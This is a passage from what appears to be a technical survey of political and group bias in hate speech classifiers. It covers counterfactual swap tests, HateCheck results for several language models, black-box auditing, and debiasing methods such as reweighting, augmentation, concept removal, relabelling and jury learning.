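Posts from two political sides differ in topic, tone and vocabulary as well as in opinion, and any of these differences could cause a gap in error rates. A controlled test changes only one element of a text, such as the name of a party, and compares the classifier's answers. Debevc and colleagues say their results on hate speech cannot support claims about what causes harm to a group without tests of this kind.

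Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, state the requirement formally. A classifier passes if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text x and every version x′ that names a different group, where f is the score and ε is a small tolerance. Their ordinary toxicity model failed badly. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. On short, non-toxic comments from a real forum, swapping the group changed the score by an average of 0.14.

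Passing such a test doesn't guarantee equal error rates. A classifier that wrongly flags quotations, whichever party they name, will still flag more posts from the side that quotes its opponents more. A classifier can also have equal error rates and fail the test. Garg and colleagues point out that it can be right about each name in its usual contexts and wrong when the names are swapped.

### HateCheck

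HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2021, is a set of 3,728 short English test cases for hate speech classifiers. The cases are divided into 29 functional tests, each covering one ability, such as recognising hate despite odd spelling or not flagging counterspeech. The team chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society groups. Some tests pair hateful sentences with acceptable ones that use similar words, so a classifier that relies on the words alone will misclassify one of the two.

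Most of the cases come from templates, which are sentences with a blank for a group's name, such as "I have so much disdain for these ___." The seven groups are women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

HateCheck has no political groups, and political belief is not on its list of protected characteristics. It also doesn't cover every group equally, because only some groups have reclaimed a slur. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten more languages, drops reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

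A model can also score well because it has learned the test. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, trained a classifier on some of the HateCheck cases. The classifier improved mainly on related tests, while its performance on ordinary hate speech data fell.

### Swapping parties, politicians and causes

A tester can build a political version by replacing the groups with parties, politicians or causes. Comparing a classifier's output for "Labour voters are vermin" and "Conservative voters are vermin" tests for bias by target. Adding a party name to show who is speaking, as in the Austrian experiment on immigration statements, tests for bias by speaker. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) adds markers of the speaker's ethnicity and finds that they can flip language models' hate speech labels.

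Viewpoint is harder to isolate. "Anyone who supports the strike is an idiot" and "Anyone who opposes the strike is an idiot" express opposite views but also insult different people. A cleaner pair is "I support the strike, and the minister is an idiot" and "I oppose the strike, and the minister is an idiot", where the insult and its target stay the same.

The largest political swap test so far uses politicians' names. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put 1,319 names into 450 sentences from European news and asked seven language models, in six languages, how positive each sentence was towards the politician. That makes nearly 25 million answers. (Plisiecki and colleagues' test of a Polish model used 24 names.)

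For each sentence, they calculated the entropy of the labels, which measures how much the labels vary across names:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of names that got a particular label. The entropy is 0 if a sentence gets the same label with every name, and 1 if it is labelled negative with half the names and neutral with the other half. Every model was inconsistent in every language. On average, the models rated sentences naming left-wing, centre-left or centrist politicians more positively, and those naming right-wing or far-right politicians more negatively. The pattern was stronger in larger models, and stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

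As a control, Elbouanani and colleagues replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, age and country. The political differences mostly disappeared, which shows that the models' predictions depend on something learned about the real politicians. The researchers take this as proof that political attributes caused most of the bias, but the cause could also be an association with a corruption trial or a war, rather than ideology.

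Some swaps don't work because the new sentence deserves a different label. Garg and colleagues call these asymmetric counterfactuals, and politics is full of them:

| Original | Swapped version | Same label? |
|---|---|---|
| "Labour voters are vermin." | "Conservative voters are vermin." | Yes |
| "The Democrats won the 2020 presidential election." | "The Republicans won the 2020 presidential election." | Not for misinformation |
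| "Legalise abortion." | "Ban abortion." | Not for stance |
| "Black power!" | "White power!" | Not for hate speech, since the second is a white supremacist slogan |

In *Watching the Watchers*, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) required both versions of a sentence to have the same meaning. They also required that the name not interact with the rest of the sentence, for instance by evoking a stereotype. Elbouanani and colleagues removed sentences that swapping the name would make false or ungrammatical, such as those containing "US President Donald Trump".

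A tester could also have raters from both political sides label each version without seeing the other version, and keep only the pairs that get matching labels.

### The same sentence about seven groups

In November 2026, Wang and Song used HateCheck in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* to test whether current language models apply the same standard to every group. They gave four models the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups, of which 325 are hateful and 96 are not. Each model returned a label, a confidence score and a short reason.

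To separate the effect of the group from the difficulty of the sentence, Wang and Song calculated each group's excess error:

Δ(g) = (1/|T|) · Σₜ [ e(t, g) − (1/6) · Σₕ e(t, h) ]

T is the set of templates, and e(t, g) is 1 if the model misclassifies template t for group g and 0 otherwise. The inner sum covers the other six groups.

The model Hy4 Preview classified the template "I really can't stand ___ like you" as hateful for every group except women. For women, this template contributes 1 − 0/6 = 1. For each of the other groups, it contributes 0 − 1/6, or about −0.17. If Hy4 had missed all seven versions, every group's contribution would be 0, because the sentence would be hard for the model regardless of the group named. The formula averages these contributions over all hateful templates to get the excess false negative rate, and over all non-hateful templates to get the excess false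 positive rate.

| Model | Balanced accuracy on HateCheck | Hateful templates whose label depended on the group | Excess false negative rate for women (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 points (5.4 to 11.2) |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 points (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 points (0.4 to 3.1) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 points (−0.1 to 1.5) |

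Overall accuracy did not reveal this weakness. DeepSeek had the highest accuracy but the second-largest gap, while MiniMax had the lowest accuracy but almost no gap. Fine-tuned BERT classifiers had shown the same weakness in 2021, making about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups.

The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. They treat templates as independent, but some templates are respelled versions of others, and Hy4 tended to miss both the original and the respelling.

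Wang and Song then compared the models' explanations for different versions of the same template. Hy4's explanations described the sentence about women as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender" and the one about trans people as "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group". Hy4 missed 30 templates for women. In 22 of them, its explanation either denied that the sentence attacked a group or treated it as personal, while its explanation for at least one other group cited protected status. The same pattern appeared in 9 of the 16 templates that DeepSeek missed for women and 4 of the 6 that GLM missed.

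These reasons may not be what produced the labels. The prompt listed the label first and the reason last, so a model could have generated a label and then a justification for it. Wang and Song don't claim that the reasons produced the labels. They treat the reasons as the stated standard for each decision, which a human moderator reviewing it would also read.

Some of the gap could also reflect a real difference in meaning. DeepSeek and GLM both missed "I really am just going to murder that woman." HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse of a protected group, or of its members for belonging to it. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, whereas a speaker who says "that trans person" has chosen to mention the identity. A careful reader could therefore see a threat against "that trans person" as motivated by hate and the same threat against "that woman" as an ordinary threat. But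 this can't explain every miss, because Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which attacks women in general.

When HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, was added to the prompt, Hy4's gap fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. Wang and Song conclude that the definition left the gap unchanged. That is too strong, because the 95% interval for DeepSeek's change runs from a drop of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5, so the definition may have removed most of its gap or none of it.

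In the full set of cases, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the acceptable sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 false positives for Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes only for some groups. On identical templates, GLM's excess false-positive rate for Black people was only 3.6 points, or three or four of the 96 templates.

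The 10.4% is still real, because a Black user who posts a reclaimed slur gets flagged, and white users rarely face that problem. The controlled test shows that the group's name explains little of the gap, so a developer who removed the name's effect on GLM's output would still have most of the false positives.

Wang and Song tested only four models, all from Chinese companies, on English sentences. They did not vary the wording of the prompt except to add a definition.

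### Hostility or an opinion on policy?

Hy4 also missed hateful statements about immigrants more often, by 2.9 points. For example, HateCheck labels "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as hateful, but Hy4 treated it as legitimate political commentary on immigration policy.

There is a good argument for HateCheck's label. According to the sentence, immigrants are a danger to the country and should be kept out of public office because of where they came from, whatever they believe or have done. If "immigrants" were replaced with "Muslims" or "Black people", most readers would see discrimination. If a classifier accepts the sentence because it mentions government, people can easily disguise hostility the same way.

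On the other side, immigration status is a legal category, and who may hold office is a normal subject of law. The US Constitution bars immigrants from the presidency. The sentence contains no insult or threat, and a platform that removed it would be removing a harshly worded opinion about eligibility for office. HateCheck's definition is also ambiguous here, since it lists national origin but not immigration status. When Wang and Song added that definition to the prompt, Hy4's excess for immigrants rose to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed 13 statements that it had caught before, and the reason given in its output was that the definition didn't mention immigrants.

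The argument for Hy4's reading doesn't apply to most of HateCheck's sentences about immigrants, which are plain abuse. But for this sentence, assuming that all seven versions deserve the same label is itself a political position. A test for viewpoint bias should leave out sentences like this one or report them separately.

It would also need an equally harsh sentence from the other side, such as "Allowing any more nationalists into government will ruin our country." Even this pair is imperfect, because nationalists are defined by a belief and immigrants are not.

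### Auditing a classifier from outside

These tests require no access to a classifier beyond sending it texts and reading its answers. Unlike error rates, swap tests don't require labelled texts, because if two versions of a text deserve the same label and get different ones, at least one answer is wrong. Neither kind of test can show whether a bias came from pretraining or from the training labels, or what a platform does with the score.

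Queries cost money, and the audit of five commercial services needed five million. In January 2026, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, presented a method that needs far fewer. It estimates the difference in AUC between two groups:

1. The auditor sends the classifier a small, varied sample of texts.
2. The auditor trains two BERT models to imitate the scores that came back. Both have to match the known scores closely, but one makes the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between the two.
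3. The auditor finds the texts on which the two imitations disagree most, and sends those to the classifier next.
4. The new scores rule out some of the possible gaps, so the range narrows. The auditor repeats the process until the range is small enough and takes its midpoint as the estimate.

With a hate speech classifier, this method took an average of 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true gap, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. But Hartmann and colleagues had deliberately given that classifier a severe bias, with a gap of about 0.14. When they tested GPT-4.1 mini on matching biographies to professions, the method took 340 queries, about 80% fewer than the 1,748 needed with stratified sampling. The true gaps there were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap itself.

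The method also reduces only the number of queries. It still needs a pool of texts with known labels and groups, about 50,000 in these experiments. For political posts, paying people to label that many texts by viewpoint and by violation would probably cost much more than the queries.

An auditor with access to a system's logs can also look for the step at which a difference enters. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, did this in November with a rebuilt version of MTikGuard, a published classifier for harmful TikTok videos. They compared languages at three stages, using 790 clips:

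| Stage | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Share of a clip's text that the system keeps | Median of 57.4% for Vietnamese, 76.2% for English |
| Internal vectors | Whether a probe can identify the language | Yes from the text, no from the video |
| Decision | False positive rate | 16.7% for clips with no detected language, 8.7% for English, not significant |

The system cuts off each clip's speech and on-screen text after 64 tokens. Vietnamese takes more tokens per character, so the same limit removes more of it. The decision stage had the least evidence, because only 12 acceptable clips had no detected language, and the 16.7% represents two of them. Subasi and Chudziak estimate that a test this small had about an 11% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size.

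The input result is the useful one, although only just significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.042). The study didn't show that the lost text changed any decision. The result for the internal vectors provides little evidence about bias, since any model that reads text will represent the text's language.

The same approach could find political differences. When a post quotes a false claim and then refutes it, a 64-token limit would often cut off the refutation and leave the classifier with only the claim, a problem that retraining on counterspeech would not fix.

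### Irony, context and real prevalence

Templates work because they are simpler than real posts. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022. They tested classifiers on these tweets and on HateCheck using average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The average score was 87.2% on HateCheck and 9.4% on the tweets.

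Part of this drop occurs because hateful texts make up a much smaller share of the tweets than of the templates. A classifier that ranks texts at random has an average precision equal to that share, which was 77% for the templates Wang and Song used and about 0.7% for the tweets. But the low score on the tweets is closer to what a platform would experience.

In a larger sample of 540,000 tweets from the same day, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimated that only 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's own policy. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

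| | Balanced test of 100,000 texts | 100,000 real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 50,000 | 290 |
| Caught | 45,000 | 261 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,000 | 1,994 |
| Share of flags that are right | 98% | 12% |

GPT-5.1 had the same problem in their test, catching most of the hate only at the cost of very low precision.

Real hate speech also has different targets from those in HateCheck. *HateDay* found that attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", made up as much as 66% of the hate in German tweets. A classifier could pass every test in HateCheck even if its training data contained no attacks on political parties.

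Irony is hard to test by changing a few words. Wang and Song also gave their four models film reviews that crowdworkers had edited to reverse the sentiment. All four models misclassified the same 170 texts, and 83 of these were negative reviews edited to be positive. The models' explanations often mentioned leftover negativity or sarcasm, so the editors may have changed the words without fully changing the tone. When that happens, it is unclear whether the model or the label is wrong.

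Other posts make sense only as part of a conversation. In *HateDay*, classifiers scored a tweet replying "illegal migrants, they say it themselves" as highly hateful. The annotators had labelled it neutral, but Tonneau and colleagues say that such replies may be hateful and that the text alone isn't enough to tell.

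## Corrections to the data and the training

A developer whose classifier fails these tests can change the training examples, the penalty that training minimises, or the vectors that feed the last layer. Researchers have tried all three, mostly to reduce bias by race, gender, religion or dialect. None of the comparisons described here, including those from 2025 and 2026, tested whether a correction evens out errors between political viewpoints. However, *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) cites two attempts to debias stance classifiers, both built on counterfactual methods.

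### Reweighting and rebalancing

Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others. A common formula gives a post from group g with label y the weight

weight = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

Each post's weight is the number of posts that would share its group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the number that actually do. Suppose annotators label 10,000 posts and mark 14% of them as hostile, with rates of 10% for posts with view A and 30% for those with view B.

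| | Posts | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| View A, hostile | 800 | 1,120 | 1.40 |
| View A, not hostile | 7,200 | 6,880 | 0.96 |
| View B, hostile | 600 | 280 | 0.47 |
| View B, not hostile | 1,400 | 1,720 | 1.23 |

Training multiplies the penalty for each post by its weight. Hostile posts then make up 14% of the total weight on each side, so the viewpoint alone no longer helps predict the label. Rebalancing does something similar by deleting or duplicating posts, but deletion wastes data. To bring the hostile share of view B's posts down to 10%, the developer would have to delete 444 of the 600 hostile ones.

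Reweighting the training posts doesn't correct their labels. If 200 of view B's 600 posts labeled hostile were mislabeled by annotators who dislike that view, those mistakes still carry a third of the weight of B's posts labeled hostile. To set the weights, the developer also has to know the viewpoint of every training post.

Another approach is to penalise unequal errors directly. Gupta and colleagues add this term to the training penalty:

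λ · Σ (Eⱼ − Eₖ)²

Eⱼ is the average penalty for errors on group j, the sum covers every pair of groups, and λ sets the weight given to equality. The classifier identifies which of seven ethnic groups a post is about. The largest gap in balanced accuracy between groups fell from 21.9 to 5.5 points, and the average rose from 77.3% to 82.0%. Accuracy rose by 14 points on posts about Native Americans but fell by 3 points on posts about Black people. On a second dataset the gap shrank from 11.0 to 5.2 points but the average stayed the same, partly because the classifier got worse at the groups it had handled best.

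### Training on swapped texts

Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of training texts that name a different group and gives them the same label. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, used this procedure:

1. Train a classifier and swap the identity words in its training texts, sometimes several at once, so that "She is going to church" becomes "He is going to temple".
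2. Keep the swapped texts that get a different label from the original.
3. Give them the original's label, add them to the training data and train again.

On a set of online comments, the share of test comments whose label changed under at least one swap fell from 4.55% to 2.77%, and accuracy dropped by about 3%. The classifier was a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a transformer.

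The method depends on a good list of swaps. Lohia's list replaces "police" with "civilian" and "drugs" with "diseases". Lohia also swapped some ordinary words that had influenced the prediction, so "He is a polite white man" could become "She is a rude black woman" and keep the same label. That teaches a toxicity classifier to ignore rudeness, and may explain some of the lost accuracy. A political list would need more care, since many political swaps change the correct label.

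Logit pairing, which Garg and colleagues proposed in their paper on counterfactual fairness, adds a penalty for treating the two versions differently:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ · |f(x) − f(x′)|

Here f is usually the logit, the raw number that the model converts into a score. The ordinary model scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. Those scores correspond to logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, so the pair adds 7.8λ to the loss. The swapped text needs no label. However, the penalty is also zero if both sentences score 0.98, so the model has to learn from the labelled examples that both should score low.

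Training on swapped texts can also make error rates less equal. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested six corrections on BERT and three prompts on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, using comments that mention race, gender or religion. Some of the results for race are below, in percentages or percentage points. The gaps are between comments about Black people and those about white people, and the swap effect is the average change in the predicted label's probability when the group changes.

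| Classifier | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap | Swap effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no correction | 78.4 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| BERT, groups balanced | 79.3 | 0.3 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| BERT, swapped texts added | 76.8 | 5.9 | 18.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen, plain prompt | 69.6 | 7.1 | 13.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen, examples in the prompt | 70.2 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen, instruction to be fair | 70.4 | 4.3 | 11.1 | 2.0 |

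Adding swapped texts nearly removed the swap effect but made both error gaps much wider. The retrained classifier may rely more on differences in topic and tone between the comments about the two groups. A developer who ran only a swap test would have missed the wider error gaps.

The instruction to be fair worked better on Qwen than adding examples. It also cut the difference in false positive rates between religious groups from 21.1 to 4.7, though accuracy became slightly less equal between those groups. No method improved every measure for every type of bias.

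Fixing one bias can also worsen another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four corrections to ten language models and found that reducing one kind of bias, such as gender bias, often increased others. It measured stereotypes rather than classification errors, but the finding is a good reason to retest a classifier for political bias after correcting it for racial bias.

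### Penalties on identity words

A developer can also penalise a classifier for relying on particular words:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + α · importance of the identity words

One way to measure a word's importance is to delete it and see how much the score changes. If "My Muslim neighbours are moving" scores 0.7 and "My neighbours are moving" scores 0.2, the importance of "Muslim" is 0.5.

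Wang and colleagues tried several versions of this penalty on the same kinds of comments. The penalty consistently narrowed the gaps in false negative rates, with little loss of accuracy. But they chose α separately for each fairness measure, so a single classifier may not have all the improvements they report.

The penalty can also hide remaining bias from an auditor. Some auditors look at a model's attention weights to see which words it relied on, but these weights became much less useful for finding biased decisions after training with a penalty on attention. Deleting words to see how the model's output changed still worked, so an auditor should use a different measure of word importance from the one used in training.

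If the penalty weight α is too high, the classifier can no longer use the target of an attack to identify hate speech. "I hate Muslims" is hate speech and "I hate Mondays" isn't, but the only difference is the word "Muslims," which the penalty trains the model to ignore. The method also works poorly for viewpoints, which people can express without any particular word.

### Hiding the group from the classifier

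Adversarial training tries to remove the group from the vector that represents the text. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the group from this vector, while the main model learns to do its task and make the adversary fail:

main model's penalty = task penalty − λ · adversary's penalty

The weakness is that beating one adversary doesn't prove the information is gone. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, cite earlier work in which new classifiers of the same design could often still recover the group. They proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works on the finished vectors. It trains a linear classifier to predict the group, takes the direction w that this classifier uses, and removes it from every vector x:

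x′ = x − (w · x / w · w) w

Other directions usually still carry some of the information, so INLP trains a new classifier on the changed vectors and repeats the step until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on word vectors that a linear classifier could sort into male-associated and female-associated with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

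For a classifier like BERT, linear removal may be enough, because the last layer is linear. The developer removes information about the group (here, viewpoint) just before that layer and then retrains the layer. The guarantee that a linear classifier can't detect the group applies only to the data as a whole, so viewpoint could still be detectable among hostile posts alone. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train the classifier for each round of removal on examples with a single task label. They also say that hiding a group does not in general equalise error rates.

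LEACE, a newer method, finds the answer in one step. It looks for the matrix P that changes the vectors least while leaving no linear link to the group z:

minimise E‖Px − x‖², subject to Cov(Px, z) = 0

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, used LEACE to remove information about document type from the embeddings of US bills, executive orders and newspaper articles before grouping them by topic. Without this step, the groups partly reflected document type. With one model, the removal raised purity, which measures how far each group consists of a single topic, from 0.33 to 0.48.

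Kiepura, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, found that nonlinear models could sometimes recover much of the removed information even when linear models performed close to chance. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a removal method that also targets curved boundaries between groups. Nonlinear recovery matters most for large language models, where many nonlinear layers may follow the point of removal. This could be one reason removing the partisan direction from Llama did not reliably make its text neutral.

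Shen and colleagues' software library lets researchers compare several methods on the same data. The two tasks are labeling the sentiment of tweets in African American or standard American English and predicting the occupations of men and women from biographies. The fairness score is based on the gap in recall between groups, and a score of 100 means no gap.

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: fairness |
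|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.3 | 61.2 | 82.3 | 85.1 |
| Rebalancing | 75.4 | 87.8 | 83.8 | 90.5 |
| One adversary | 75.6 | 89.3 | 81.7 | 90.7 |
| Several adversaries | 75.6 | 90.4 | 81.9 | 90.6 |
| INLP | 73.3 | 85.6 | 82.3 | 88.6 |

Rebalancing did almost as well as the adversarial methods and is the easiest correction to use. It was also the only correction that clearly improved both accuracy and fairness on the biographies. All the corrections raised accuracy on the tweets, which can happen when a shortcut works in the training data but not in the test data.

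Small differences between the methods may come from tuning. Shen and colleagues got better results from adversarial training and INLP than those in the original papers, because they chose the settings more carefully.

### When the task needs the politics

Removing information about a group from a classifier can also remove other information correlated with it. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, give the example of a program that reads CVs. Removing information about gender can make the program worse at recognising professions, because many professions are mostly male or mostly female.

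The overlap between party and stance is often much larger. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 tweets about abortion, half by Democrats and half by Republicans, and 90% of each party's tweets take the party's usual position. Suppose also that each tweet's vector has two numbers, s and p. The first, s, is 1 for support of abortion rights and −1 for opposition. The second, p, is 1 for a Democrat and −1 for a Republican. The correlation between s and p is 0.8, and the only linear combinations uncorrelated with party are multiples of s − 0.8p.

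| Tweets | Number | s | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat, supports | 450 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Republican, supports | 50 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Democrat, opposes | 50 | −1 | −1.8 |
| Republican, opposes | 450 | −1 | −0.2 |

A perfect classifier could still separate the two stances, but 900 of the tweets are now close to the boundary. Real vectors contain noise, so many of those tweets would end up on the wrong side.

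Holstege and colleagues propose SPLICE, which adds the condition that the link between the vectors and the task label must stay the same. This can help if the last layer stays frozen. But they prove that if the developer refits an ordinary linear last layer without a penalty on large weights, SPLICE and LEACE give exactly the same predictions. What the classifier loses then depends only on which directions the method removes.

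Adding political information can improve a stance classifier. In *POLITICS*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a model to compare articles on the same story from outlets with different ideologies, and it detected stance better than earlier models. Chatterjee and Bauer's theme and tone supervision also added information, with mixed results. Removing information about party makes more sense for a classifier used to enforce rules against abuse, where an author's party should be irrelevant.

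### A second classifier for one dialect

Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, took a different approach with a system called HxEnsemble:

1. An ordinary BERT classifier judges each tweet. If it finds the tweet acceptable, that decision stands.
2. If it flags the tweet, another program estimates whether the tweet is in African American English.
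3. If so, a second BERT classifier makes the final decision. This one has had extra training on tweets by African American authors.

HxEnsemble uses the specialist classifier's output as the final decision, whereas the partisan ensemble combines the outputs of several models. The specialist can reverse wrongful flags but can't detect abuse that the first classifier missed.

Halevy and colleagues compared HxEnsemble against MinDiff, which penalises differences between the two dialects' scores, and against a penalty on word importance. "False positives" means the false positive rate for tweets in African American English. All figures are percentages.

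| Method | 87,371 tweets: accuracy | False positives | 134,457 tweets: accuracy | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.3 | 22.9 | 91.5 | 30.0 |
| Word importance penalty | 94.3 | 20.6 | 91.1 | 39.2 |
| MinDiff | 82.4 | 8.2 | 63.2 | 36.2 |
| HxEnsemble | 94.3 | 18.3 | 91.4 | 27.7 |

HxEnsemble reduced false positives on both datasets with almost no loss of accuracy. The 8.2% figure for MinDiff is misleading because MinDiff also missed more than half of the toxic tweets in the dialect. Its results varied so much between runs that the training probably failed in some of them.

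The improvement from HxEnsemble is very uncertain. The first test set contained only about 17 acceptable tweets in African American English, and the average number wrongly flagged fell by less than one, from 3.9 to 3.1. The system still flagged tweets in the dialect 3.2 times as often as tweets in standard American English.

The dialect detector also made mistakes. It mistook a hateful message telling Haitians to kill themselves for African American English, and the specialist classifier then overrode the first classifier's correct flag. A political version would need a program to detect people's views. Under a repressive government, that program could be used to list suspected dissidents, which could do far more harm than a wrongful flag.

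### Correcting the labels instead

Halevy and colleagues read the 17 errors that HxEnsemble made in one run on tweets in the dialect, and attributed six of them to wrong labels. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues tested whether correcting labels works better than correcting the training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on tweets from the same source as Halevy and colleagues' first dataset.

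One debiasing method trains the classifier alongside a deliberately biased model that sees only a tweet's dialect or its swear words. Because the biased model already accounts for what those features predict, training does less to make the main classifier rely on them. The developer discards the biased model after training. Another method keeps only the third of the training data whose labels are hardest for the model to predict.

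For the relabelling test, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 translate tweets from African American English into the English typical of white users. If annotators had labelled a tweet toxic but a classifier labelled its translation non-toxic, the researchers changed the tweet's label to non-toxic. They changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets, and when they reviewed a sample of 50 changes, they agreed with 84%.

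They then measured the false positive rate for tweets in the dialect. They also measured the share of tweets flagged in a separate collection, written by users who had reported their race. All figures are percentages.

| Training | False positives in the dialect | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8 | 7.2 | 12.6 |
| With a dialect-only model | 16.1 | 7.5 | 12.6 |
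| Hardest third of the data | 13.7 | 6.4 | 11.7 |
| Relabelled data | 12.7 | 6.9 | 10.6 |

Relabelling beat the best debiasing method by only one point on false positives. It had a clearer advantage on the gap between authors, which it cut from 5.4 to 3.7 points, while training on the hardest examples left that gap almost unchanged.

Debiasing a classifier by training it with a model that saw only swear words cut the false positive rate for tweets containing swear words from 64.7% to 43.7%. But it also lowered overall accuracy from 94.2% to 89.7% and raised the false positive rate for tweets that mention a minority from 10.2% to 14.0%.

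Debiasing worked less well than hoped, largely because these methods still treat the original labels as correct. If annotators have marked friendly tweets in a dialect as toxic, a classifier trained to predict their labels will learn the same mistake. The test labels also contain these mistakes, so these figures may understate how much relabelling helped.

The relabelling was crude because the translations sometimes removed swearing along with the dialect. Zhou and colleagues warn against using it in practice and recommend recruiting annotators who speak the dialect. In the Polish sentiment model, deleting the texts that named politicians removed most of the party gap, but it also left less training data about politicians.

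### Keeping the annotators' disagreement

Developers who relabel data assume that each text has a correct label. When annotators disagree for political reasons, developers can instead train the classifier to predict the disagreement.

The simplest way to keep annotators' disagreement in the training data is to train on soft labels, the share of annotators who chose each label, instead of the majority label. But the resulting score doesn't show who disagreed, so a post that divides annotators at random and one that divides them by party can both get 0.6.

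A model with one output per annotator keeps that information. All the outputs share the same layers and the same vector, but each annotator has a separate last layer. For each text, the training penalty covers only the people who labelled it:

penalty = −Σₐ log pₐ(yₐ)

Here yₐ is annotator a's label and pₐ is the probability the model assigns to it. The developer can then compare the predicted answers of different annotators, but this requires many labels from each one. With the smaller version of BERT, each annotator's output has 768 weights, and 15 labelled posts are far too few to set them well.

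Jury learning predicts how people with given characteristics would label a text, and lets the developer choose who is on the jury. Suppose 60% of the available annotators support a strike and the rest oppose it. Annotators on each side call attacks on their own side hostile 80% of the time and attacks on the other side hostile 20% of the time.

| | Supporters | Opponents | All annotators | Jury with equal numbers |
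|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on strikers | 80% | 20% | 56% | 50% |
| Attacks on the employer | 20% | 80% | 44% | 50% |

Under a majority rule, the full pool would label attacks on strikers hostile and attacks on the employer acceptable. The equal jury gives both the same score, which provides no reason to treat the two sides differently. The score doesn't determine whether the platform should remove such posts.

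Predicted jurors may represent real people poorly. In the *Whose Preferences?* experiment, training on a group's answers usually did not improve predictions of those answers. Some systems also give more weight to people from the group a post is about, which requires a program to identify that group. Gupta and colleagues warn that if this program often misidentifies the group, the toxicity classifier will learn the wrong patterns for that group.

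A more basic objection is that someone must choose the jury, and that choice can decide the result. A company could pick jurors who share its politics, or give in to a government that demands seats for its supporters. Giving every view equal seats is also a political choice, since a view held by 5% of people then has as much influence as one held by 95%.

Defenders of explicit juries can reply that majority voting also has a jury, made up of whoever signed up for the work. In the first study of *Annotators with Attitudes*, liberals outnumbered conservatives two to one. Nobody had to defend that mix as a fair panel, but a majority vote would have favored liberals on every post where the two sides disagreed. This is a good answer to anyone who considers the majority label neutral, although it doesn't settle who should choose the jurors. An explicit jury at least lets outsiders see who was chosen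 and lets the developer count how many labels would change with a different jury.

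## Corrections to the decision after training

Many platforms and researchers can't retrain their classifier because another company runs it, so they can change only its input and how they use its output. They can rewrite the prompt, for example by adding a definition or explaining the difference between using and mentioning a slur. They can also change the rule that turns the model's scores into decisions. Users of an open model can also shift its internal vectors along a partisan direction.

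### A different threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues proposed a simple rule of this kind, in which each group gets its own threshold. Suppose a platform has labelled 1,000 acceptable and 100 violating posts from each side of a debate. It counts how many of them score above each possible threshold:

| Threshold | View A: acceptable posts flagged | View A: violations caught | View B: acceptable posts flagged | View B: violations caught |
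|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 90 | 160 | 95 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 88 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 65 | 50 | 78 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 40 | 20 | 60 |

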